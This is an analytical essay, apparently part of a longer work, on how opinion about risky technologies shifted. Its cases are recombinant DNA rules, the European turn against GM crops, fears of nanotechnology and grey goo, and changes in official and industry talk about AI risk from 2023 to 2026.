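Kingdon's framework fits this episode quite well. Congress had a problem, a choice of proposals and politicians who wanted to act. The policy window closed when the specialists who had defined the problem said it was much smaller than they had thought. The existing guidelines helped close it, because they let members of Congress believe someone was already in charge.

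### Why scientists changed their minds

The key evidence concerned K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. It came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s and had been kept in laboratories ever since. Two British researchers told the Asilomar meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but few people there had time to absorb the point. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether an inserted gene could turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. They thought it could not, because K-12 no longer settled easily in the human gut and a bacterium needs many genes working together to cause disease.

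Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama is one example of this change. In August 1974 he sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum that asked for tighter restrictions than Berg's panel had proposed, and he promised to stop some of his own experiments. He then began building a version of K-12 that could not survive outside the laboratory, and learned in the process how poorly even the ordinary strain survived there. In April 1977 he wrote to the director of the NIH to argue for looser guidelines.

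Other findings also made the experiments seem less dangerous. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which cells must cut out before they can make the right protein. Bacteria generally can't do this, so a piece of animal DNA copied straight into a bacterium is unlikely to make a working protein. Researchers also learned that species exchange DNA in nature, which made doing so in the laboratory seem less novel. In 1979 Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH reported an experiment that came close to testing Pollack's fear. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Almost none of the mice became infected.

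The historian Susan Wright argued in 1986 that scientists had claimed more than this evidence supported. The Falmouth group had considered whether K-12 could start an epidemic, which left open the risks from other host organisms and from bacteria that made a hormone or a toxin inside a laboratory worker. Scientists had few direct tests in 1977, so her objection to their confidence at that time is strong. The later record weakens it, because Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that researchers had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Berg and Singer were defending their own decisions, but a serious outbreak would have been hard to hide.

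Scientists also had interests in the outcome. Under the rules, many experiments could be done only in a few expensive laboratories, and the bills in Congress threatened researchers' freedom to choose their own work. Some also had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method in November 1974, four months after both men signed the letter asking for a pause. Boyer founded Genentech with a young investor, Robert Swanson, in April 1976. Yi describes a race to clone the insulin gene in which a team at Boyer's university broke the NIH rules. Genentech won with a gene built from chemicals, which was not subject to the strict conditions for human DNA.

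Commercial interest probably doesn't explain the first change of mind. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work and still came to think the risks overstated, and Curtiss changed his mind through his own experiments. Cohen's motives are harder to judge. He lobbied hard against legislation, and Yi says that Cohen avoided joining a company partly to protect his credibility, although he did advise one. Many more scientists wanted to get on with the research than wanted to sell it, and that would have made them readier to accept reassuring evidence. According to Distillations magazine, Berg was asked on television in March 1977, in the middle of the dispute, whether he regretted speaking out. He said that it had been right at the time but that he was not sure what he would do if he faced the choice again.

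The guidelines changed more slowly than opinion.

| Date | Change to the NIH guidelines |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | First version, with strict containment and some prohibited experiments |
| December 1978 | First substantial relaxation, and a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more experiments, and less reporting |
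| July 1981 | Most K-12 research exempt |
| April 1982 | More rules relaxed, but the rest still mandatory for institutions with NIH funds |

Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar meeting, proposed in 1981 that the guidelines become a voluntary code. The NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory. Fredrickson had preferred guidelines to law because officials could revise them easily, and the revisions in the table support his view. Scientists could loosen the rules in steps as evidence came in, which is one reason people later cited Asilomar as a model for governing AI.

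By 1980 the excitement about genetic engineering was commercial. In June the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that inventors could patent living things made in a laboratory. On 14 October Genentech sold a million shares to the public at $35 each. The price reached $88 within an hour and ended the day at about $71, although the company had no medicine on sale. Its insulin reached American patients in 1982.

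### Europe turns against approved crops

Genetic engineering next became a mass controversy over food. Under a 1990 European law, a company that wanted to sell a genetically modified (GM) crop applied to one member state, and the European Commission settled disputes if governments could not agree. Opponents could press their case with fifteen governments, each of which could object to a crop and then refuse to apply the result.

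At first shoppers seemed relaxed about GM food. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. On 20 March the British government, whose ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had probably passed to people and killed some of them. Two weeks later the Commission approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its own weedkiller.

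BSE was unrelated to genetic engineering, but it taught people that officials could be wrong about food. The next novel food was GM soya, which shoppers could not avoid as they could the purée. American exporters mixed GM and ordinary soybeans in the same cargoes, and food companies put soya in a great many processed products. Greenpeace activists met the ships in European ports that autumn.

News broke in February 1997 that Scottish scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. Newspapers covered both cloning and the modification of soybeans as genetic engineering, although the techniques are different. In January the European Commission had approved a GM maize against the wishes of nearly every member state, and Austria and Luxembourg banned it. About 1.2 million Austrians, roughly a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food that April.

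The worst alarm in Britain came later. Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, fed rats potatoes that carried an insect-killing protein from snowdrops. In August 1998, before any journal had published the work, he said on television that the rats had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems. The institute suspended him. In February 1999 more than twenty scientists publicly backed him, and GM food filled the front pages. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reviewed the experiments and found the design too flawed to support a conclusion. The review made little difference to the main British supermarkets, which within a few months had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own brands.

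The order of events suggests that Pusztai was not the cause of the worry about GM food. Austria had acted against GM crops eighteen months before his interview, and the supermarket chain Iceland had dropped GM ingredients in the spring of 1998. His case greatly intensified an existing worry, and the institute's treatment of him made that worry look justified to people who already distrusted officials.

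### The halt to approvals and the trade case

The EU approved its last GM crop under the old system in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. Enough governments refused to vote in favour that no application succeeded, although no law declared a moratorium. The EU passed the rules in 2003 and approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn in May 2004.

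In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's halt on approvals at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had broken a trade agreement through "undue delay" in its approvals. It also found that six member countries' bans on approved products were not based on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe. Its decision had little effect on planting. In 2015 the EU gave members a legal right to ban cultivation, and more than half used it for all or part of their territory. EU farmers grow one type of GM maize, mostly in Spain.

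Most European governments and shops remained hostile after approvals started again in 2004, so the legal change did not show that opinion had softened. Food companies could see from the new labels which ingredients shoppers might avoid, and they left those ingredients out.

### Why the United States did not follow

The United States had no backlash, although Americans had the same soybeans and news about Dolly, and had an earlier GM food in the Flavr Savr tomato of 1994. In *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, Matthew Nisbet and Mike Huge (2006) attributed this to who had authority to decide and how newspapers covered the decisions. They tracked articles on plant biotechnology in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004 and compared them with events in government.

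The government had decided in 1986 that existing laws were enough and had divided GM products among three agencies that already regulated food, farming and pesticides. The agencies judged each product more by its properties than by how it was made. This kept decisions in technical proceedings where companies and scientists had the advantage. Newspapers mostly left the subject to science and business reporters, who wrote about discoveries and markets. Control of the issue stayed with what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly.

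In 1999 a Cornell University experiment suggested that pollen from insect-resistant maize could harm monarch butterflies, and protesters at the WTO meeting in Seattle complained about GM food. In September 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells, and companies recalled them. Press attention to GM food rose sharply, and journalists outside the science and business pages gave more space to conflict and ethics. Attention then fell again without a major new law being passed.

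Venue explains the modest attention better than it explains what Americans thought. A 1999 survey comparison by George Gaskell and colleagues pointed to another explanation, that Americans trusted their food regulators more than Europeans did. That fits the timing of BSE, although American trust may have been higher because regulators had avoided a public fight. Low attention also did not mean approval. In the 2015 Pew survey already cited on nuclear power, 57% of the American public called GM food generally unsafe and 37% called it safe.

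Opponents eventually turned to the states. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, and Congress replaced it in 2016 with a weaker national rule. The food industry preferred one federal standard to fifty different ones, so a small state was able to force a national law on a subject Congress had avoided for twenty years.

### What the press counts and Eurobarometer show

Martin Bauer, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, worked with Gaskell, John Durant and teams across Europe to measure biotechnology coverage in leading newspapers in twelve countries from 1973 onward. They coded each sampled article for its subject, its frame and whether it stressed benefits or risks. The frames came partly from Gamson and Modigliani's work on nuclear power. Coverage grew slowly through the 1970s and 1980s and much faster in the 1990s. It was mostly favorable until the mid-1990s, long after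 the recombinant DNA dispute had ended, and usually presented biotechnology as progress.

Bauer's *Controversial medical and agri-food biotechnology* (2002) extended the British count to 1999 and separated "red" (medical) biotechnology from "green" (crops and food). Newspapers had increasingly presented red uses as desirable and green uses as undesirable. He compared surveys from 1996 and 1999 and found that the public, especially newspaper readers, drew the same contrast more sharply after the controversy. He concluded that the fight over food had shielded medical biotechnology from criticism.

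The two surveys questioned different people, and readers choose newspapers that suit them, so this design can't prove that coverage changed anyone's mind. It does make a general fear of genetic engineering a less likely explanation, because support for medical uses did not fall as much as support for food uses.

The Eurobarometer surveys, funded by the European Commission, show the same split. Interviewers visited about 1,000 people in each member state in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010, and asked whether biotechnology would improve life over the next twenty years. Optimism fell from 1991 to 1999 and then recovered. The decline began five years before the BSE announcement, so BSE cannot be the whole cause.

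From 1996 the interviewers also described particular uses and asked whether each was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. People strongly supported genetic tests for disease and medicines made by modified bacteria. They were less supportive of GM food, and least supportive of modifying animals to supply organs for people. Support for GM crops and food fell in most countries between 1996 and 1999, while support for medical uses stayed high. The researchers found that people would accept some risk if a use seemed useful and moral, and that moral doubts could outweigh usefulness. GM soya did badly on usefulness because its benefits went to farmers and Monsanto.

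| Who was asked | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public, 2002 | Will biotechnology improve life or make it worse? | 44% | 17% | +0.44 |
| EU public, 2010 | Should GM food be encouraged? | 23% | 61% | −0.45 |
| US public, 2015 | Is GM food generally safe? | 37% | 57% | −0.21 |
| Members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 2015 | Is GM food generally safe? | 88% | 11% | +0.78 |

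The questions differ too much for small gaps between rows to be meaningful. But the two European rows come from the same series and have opposite signs, so Europeans turned against one use of genetic engineering rather than the technology as a whole. In 2010, 53% still expected biotechnology to improve life. As with nuclear power, most scientists stayed in favour while much of the public did not.

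### Gene-edited plants in 2026

Newer methods, especially the CRISPR technique of 2012, can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The EU's top court ruled in July 2018 that such plants still fell under the GMO law of 2001, which had replaced the 1990 law. The European Commission proposed separate rules in July 2023, and Parliament and the member states adopted them on 17 June 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1388. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and until then gene-edited plants need the same approval as any other GM crop.

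The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes the regulation's two categories of plants. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law will treat them like conventional plants. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which stay under the GMO rules and need a risk assessment and an authorisation. Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide be kept out of category 1, so the strict rules still apply to crops with the traits that Europeans rejected in the 1990s.

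The EU still has no equivalent route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). Even so, the change for plants is the largest loosening of the rules since the dispute began, and it came almost eight years after the court's ruling.

Opponents have gone back to the courts. Slovakia has asked the EU's Court of Justice to review the regulation, and a German association of organic plant breeders has sued separately, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* on GMWatch, a campaign site that opposes GM crops. The organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) wants Austria, which voted against the regulation, to support Slovakia's case. It argues that the new rules violate the precautionary principle and take away consumers' freedom to choose. Shoppers made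 the same complaint about choice in 1996, over unlabelled soya.

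## Nanotechnology: why the feared backlash stayed small

By the early 2000s scientists and officials had watched Europe turn against GM crops, and many feared that nanotechnology would be next. Nanotechnology means making and controlling structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, where a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. At this scale a material can have different chemical and electrical properties, which make it useful to engineers but may also make it toxic.

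The first large funding announcement for nanotechnology and the first major alarm about it came less than eight weeks apart. On 21 January 2000, President Bill Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) promised "the next industrial revolution" and a budget increase of $227 million, or 84%. That would bring annual federal spending on nanotechnology to $497 million, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia joins national charge into 21st century nanotechnology revolution*.

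On 13 March 2000, *Wired* magazine went on sale with a 20,000-word essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay, stressed how unusual it was for a leader of an optimistic industry to ask scientists to step back from some of their work. Brown and Duguid replied that in the 1950s some futurists had promised a small reactor in every home while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse, and that neither prediction had come true.

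Nuclear power had more than a decade of enthusiasm before its critics received attention, but nanotechnology had no such period, at least as a government programme.

### Assemblers, grey goo and sticky fingers

The danger that Joy saw in nanotechnology went back to *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler imagined "molecular assemblers", devices that would build products atom by atom, with perfect precision and no pollution. A single assembler would handle too few atoms to make anything visible, so a factory would need vast numbers of them. Drexler proposed that the assemblers copy themselves to reach those numbers.

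If an assembler takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself and every copy does the same, there are 2^(*t*/1000) assemblers after *t* seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion. Drexler calculated that they would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. Growing from one ton to the mass of the Earth takes about 72 more doublings, or 20 hours. Without a signal to stop, the assemblers would turn everything within reach into more of themselves, a mass that people called "grey goo". The calculation assumes that nothing slows the growth before the material runs out, as did the one for mineral reserves in *The Limits to Growth*.

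Discussion of Drexler's ideas was fairly friendly in the 1990s. Then Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, attacked them in *Scientific American* in 2001. An assembler would need some kind of fingers to move atoms, and those fingers would also be made of atoms. Smalley argued that they would be too fat to pick up and place single atoms precisely, and too sticky to let go of them.

Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He also pointed out that living cells assemble complicated molecules, so molecular assembly must be possible in principle. Cells are good evidence that tiny machinery can copy itself, but weaker evidence that Drexler's designs would work, because Smalley was objecting to devices that place atoms mechanically, and cells rely on chemistry.

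The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 without settling the matter. Business leaders and officials treated the exchange as a win for Smalley, according to Rip and van Amerom's chapter "Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology" in *Governing Future Technologies* (Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues, 2010). In the same weeks, Congress was finishing a nanotechnology research law. The House version ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final version changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already knew well.

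In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wrote that nano-manufacturing would not need machines that replicate on their own, and that military use was a more immediate threat. Drexler no longer saw self-replication as the main danger, but he still had molecular manufacturing as a goal. Journalists nevertheless reported that he had admitted grey goo was a fantasy. Drexler said he had been excluded because researchers had secured their funding and no longer needed a prophet. In 2007 a British research council gave £2.5 million to a project to invent a machine that builds materials molecule by molecule.

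### A novel, a campaign and a prince

In Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, published in November 2002, swarms of engineered particles escape from a laboratory and hunt people. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* predicted that a Hollywood film would follow. The nanoscientist Wolfgang Heckl told a Canadian newspaper that researchers could lose funding if enough frightened readers called their senators.

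The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM crops, published the 80-page *The Big Down* in January 2003. News reports differed over what it wanted to stop. Times Higher Education reported that it wanted a moratorium on research. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group wanted to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials and shut down research only on molecular manufacturing, a much narrower demand. In *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003), the group pointed out that only four pages of *The Big Down* dealt with molecular manufacturing. The rest covered subjects such as monopolies, jobs and the health effects of particles.

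Prince Charles, then heir to the British throne, had ordered several copies. On 27 April 2003 the *Mail on Sunday* reported that he was worried about grey goo. The chemist Harry Kroto, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Smalley, accused him of "a complete disconnection from reality", and the science minister publicly denied that grey goo was possible. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) described the scientists' nightmare that the public would reject nanotechnology as Britain had rejected GM food.

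Campaigners may not have done the most to spread the idea of grey goo. When the ETC Group searched the internet in 2004, most of the mentions it found came from scientists and promoters worried that the public had misunderstood. The group had an interest in that result, and had itself listed grey goo as a concern in 2003. In July 2004 Prince Charles wrote in a newspaper that he had never believed in grey goo.

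### From runaway machines to toxic particles

The British government responded to the row in June 2003 by commissioning a study from two national academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, appeared on 29 July 2004. The academies used the plural because the activities had nothing in common except their tiny dimensions, so it made no sense to call nanotechnology as a whole safe or dangerous. They dismissed grey goo as not worth researching.

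They took nanoparticles much more seriously. They recommended that regulators treat a known chemical in nanoparticle form as a new one, and that companies stop using nanoparticles in sunscreens and cosmetics until scientists had studied them further. The argument for caution is that if small size gives a particle new properties, some may be harmful, and tests on the ordinary material won't reveal them.

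There was already some evidence of harm. In March 2004 the scientist Eva Oberdörster announced that buckyballs, cage-shaped molecules of carbon, damaged the brains of fish, although critics questioned her methods. In May the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared the possible risks of nanotubes, tiny carbon cylinders, with those of asbestos. Another reinsurer, Munich Re, had warned about nanotechnology in 2002 and drawn hardly any response. Swiss Re's warning drew a worldwide response, probably because toxicologists now had results to discuss. In 2008 a British and American team strengthened the comparison with asbestos by linking one type of nanotube to similar reactions in rodents.

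Toxicologists could test particles, unlike assemblers, which did not exist. Agencies could regulate particles, and companies could discuss them without seeming to endorse science fiction. In 2003 the NanoBusiness Alliance, an American trade group, called a fairly mild report commissioned by Greenpeace "industrial terrorism". By October 2004 its representatives sat with campaigners and scientists on a council on the risks of nanoparticles. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House science committee, had called the same report extreme, but in 2005 he wanted more money for safety research. In *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004), the ETC Group remarked that governments were discussing particle risks more openly than a year earlier.

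Elites therefore changed their minds about which risk mattered, but they never turned against the technology, so this was not a reversal.

### Little news and few opinions

Alarm among elites was not enough to turn the public against nanotechnology or cut off its funding. Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield (2011), in *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication*, put American spending on the national nanotechnology initiative since 2000 at over $14 billion. That averages more than $1.2 billion a year, well over twice the first budget request.

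Press coverage is the best record of how far the alarm spread. Friedman and Egolf (2011), in *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks*, searched 20 American and nine British newspapers and two wire services from 2000 to 2009. Of the roughly 2,200 articles they found and read, 367 described a risk to health or the environment. That is fewer than 37 a year across 31 news sources, and only 4.1% of these articles appeared on a front page.

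| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk articles, 2000–2009 | 248 | 119 |
| Share that mention runaway technology | 18.5% | 49.6% |
| Share that mention health risks | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| Share that mention environmental risks | 70.2% | 60.5% |
| Share that mention regulation | 44% | 43% |

An article can count in several rows. Stories about runaway machines appeared mostly before 2005, especially in Britain, where Charles's remarks made news. From 2004 reporters wrote more about scientific studies, and then about regulation. *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News* (2007), from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Wilson Center in Washington, reported that American stories on risk rose from 36 in 2005 to 57 in 2006. The project was itself one of the main sources of such stories. By 2009 Friedman and Egolf's sources carried only about 17 American stories on risk.

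Risk articles made up 5.9% of the more than 6,200 articles that mentioned nanotechnology. The true share is probably a little higher, because Friedman and Egolf screened the risk articles by hand but counted every passing mention in the total. Their sample also left out the British tabloids, where one might expect the most coverage of grey goo. Anderson and colleagues studied 18 British daily and Sunday papers in 2003 and 2004, at the height of the scare, and found safety issues in only 9% of articles, mostly in the more serious papers.

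News coverage emphasized benefits over risks. According to the Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News*, almost 71% of a sample of American news items named a benefit and 24% named a risk, most often the risk of losing money on an investment. Because an item could name both, the difference gives only a rough tone score of about +0.5. Germany's risk assessment agency (BfR) found the same emphasis in the German press. In its *Risk perception of nanotechnology*, coverage peaks at 248 articles in 2004 and falls to 170 in 2007.

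Many people never formed a view of nanotechnology. Pidgeon and colleagues summarise a review of 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan between 2002 and 2009. In the 11 that asked comparable questions about familiarity, more than 51% of respondents said they knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology. In seven of the nine surveys that asked people to weigh benefits against risks, the benefits came out ahead, but an average of 44% were unsure.

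Answers like these are fragile, since people may make up an opinion when a pollster asks for one. Pidgeon and colleagues think that many respondents rely on a general belief that new technology is good for society. Longer discussions have had mixed results. In one early American study, most participants still thought the benefits outweighed the risks after several hours of talk. Other groups remained just as ambivalent as they learned more, and much of their ambivalence was about whether government and industry would look after the public's interests.

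Technical experts were in some respects more worried than the public. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* reports a survey in which over 30% of scientists were concerned about risks to human health, compared with 20% of the public. For pollution, the figures were 20% and 15%. The public worried more about losing privacy and jobs. University scientists and engineers were also the people newspapers quoted most often as raising risks, ahead of environmental groups. With nuclear power, the public had worried while most scientists had not.

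### The experts' fear of public fear

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, called insiders' anxiety about a public backlash "nanophobia-phobia". In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he collected beliefs that people in the field acted on without checking. One was that the public first loves a new technology and then recoils from it. The chemist Vicki Colvin, who ran a centre for environmental nanotechnology research, had presented a version of this belief in 2003, when she testified alongside Kurzweil before the House Committee on Science. She said that GM crops had gone from "wow" to "yuck" and that nanotechnology should learn from them.

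Rip objected that the "yuck" had been there from the start, because critics attacked genetic engineering in the 1970s. He was right about that decade, but European newspapers were mostly favourable to biotechnology until the mid-1990s, and support for GM food fell afterwards. Colvin's story is a fair description of one use of genetic engineering in one region, but it was a mistake to expect every technology to follow the same pattern.

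Rip had better evidence on how the public felt. According to *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), a blog post about the article, more readers of *Prey* finished the book more interested in nanotechnology and better disposed towards it. Rip had also found in 1982 that the public was much less negative about chemistry than chemists assumed. The nanoscientist Richard Jones wrote on his blog Soft Machines that he thought the most telling example was insiders' widespread dread of a film of *Prey*.

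Governments funded a good deal of research on nanotechnology's social implications partly because they feared a backlash. Soon after Clinton's announcement, officials held a workshop on the subject. They had a precedent in the Human Genome Project, whose two American funders had spent 3 to 5% of their budgets on ethical, legal and social questions. Switzerland, Germany and Britain ordered official assessments, and from 2006 the US National Science Foundation funded a centre at Santa Barbara to study, among other things, how people perceive the risks. There was also another argument for such work. Early supporters of the American initiative, including Smalley, hoped it would break down barriers between scientific disciplines and help turn academic research into products, and Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* points out that historians, sociologists and economists already study how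 to do both.

Some funders said openly that they hoped to prevent political conflict. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies (2009), for example, wanted its public opinion studies to help nanotechnology avoid the fights that had held back nuclear power and GM organisms. Rip and van Amerom note that the new American ethics programmes did not cover the dangers of molecular manufacturing, even though grey goo was the fear that had worried insiders most. Safety research received only a small percentage of nanotechnology budgets, and in 2009 the US National Academies found serious weaknesses in the government's plan for that research.

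This work is unlikely to have prevented a public backlash, because benefits were already ahead of risks in surveys from the early 2000s and most people had heard nothing about the programmes. It may have affected campaigners more, since several environmental groups stayed in the discussion and could press their case there. Pidgeon and colleagues also raise the possibility that surveys and public meetings could create worries people did not have before.

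They and Friedman and Egolf stress the lack of a large accident, but there were smaller incidents. In 2006 a German company recalled a bathroom cleaner called "Magic Nano" after it made users ill, and the aerosol turned out to be responsible. In August 2009 news came that two workers had died and five had fallen seriously ill at a Chinese paint factory that used nanoparticles, but none of the American newspapers in the sample reported it. Kingdon thought an event holds attention only if it confirms a worry people already have, and most people weren't worried about nanotechnology.

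Shoppers also had little chance to object. Companies first put "nano" on labels to attract buyers, but some removed the word or dropped the products once people began debating the risks. Siegrist and Keller found in an experiment that labelling a product as containing nanotechnology made people see more risk and less benefit in it. People also seemed more sensitive about nanotechnology in food than about nanotechnology in general.

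## AI risk in the words of governments and company leaders, 2023 to 2026

Nanotechnology worried officials and scientists but did not turn them against it. Leaders in government and industry have changed their tone on AI twice in under four years. Many warned of catastrophe in 2023. By early 2025 most were talking about investment and a race with China, and in 2026 some began to sound alarmed again. Letters, executive orders and speeches are dated, so it is fairly easy to compare what a person or office said before and after each change.

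A change in tone about AI risk doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has changed their mind. A new president may repeal a predecessor's order, or a minister may start talking about danger while keeping the same policy.

### The alarm of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no laboratory stopped. A week later the British government published a white paper on AI that promised a "pro-innovation approach" and no new law.

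On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the most advanced AI research, quotes its claim that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and the heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

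Most of the company leaders had held their views on AI risk for years when governments and newspapers began to listen in 2023. Altman called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015. Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation in 2017. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

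Some technical experts did change their minds that spring. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May. He said he used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but that he no longer did. Bengio also said his view had changed, and gave a 20% probability that AI would turn out catastrophic.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and eight more joined in September, according to a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order whose first principle was that AI "must be safe and secure". The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results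 to the government.

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its declaration had 28 signatories, including China and the United States, and focused heavily on safety, according to a later report by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The week before the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had warned that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that people need not lose sleep over it and that Britain would not rush to regulate. His government had published the white paper in March, so he went from promoting innovation to warning about loss of control in seven months without changing his policy on legislation.

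### A veto that was not a reversal

Accounts of the retreat from alarm often start in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been sued if it caused a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

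Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, but agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

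Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, when alarm about AI was still fresh, and signed another when Washington was talking about an AI race. Both times he was judging the bill, and his stated view of the danger barely changed. Company lobbying surely helped defeat SB 1047, but the veto is weak evidence that elites had stopped worrying about AI.

### From safety to opportunity, 2025

The American position changed when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day (CGTN, 2026). The 2024 Republican platform had promised this, and Trump's first administration had also treated AI mainly as a matter of American leadership. But in February 2024 Trump told an interviewer that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there, chiefly because of fake videos.

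Three weeks after the revocation, leaders met in Paris for the third summit in the series Britain had begun. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also told governments to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, since the rules might protect those companies from competitors. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

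Britain also had a new prime minister, Keir Starmer, whose Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. Starmer did not introduce such a law, and in January 2025 he launched a plan to spread AI through the economy and public services. He is a clearer example than Trump of a politician changing emphasis, but he had never spoken about extinction as Sunak had, and politicians talk about different things once they are in office.

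In May 2023, Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. He had nearly reversed his position on licensing, though his estimate of the danger may not have changed.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a roadmap for winning the "AI race". At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the American delegation openly rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The New Delhi declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, a framing that MeriTalk thought matched the Trump administration's.

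Some of the institutions created in 2023 survived under new names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute founded under Biden became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both continued to test models, and the Action Plan itself recommended evaluations of national security risks. This largely fits Downs's expectation that agencies founded while public interest is high will outlast that interest.

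### Hacking ability, incidents and pauses

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking, and asked them to use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear gain in finding them. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Amodei had been warning about catastrophe since at least 2023, so his company was acting on an old worry when it restricted a model that raised it.

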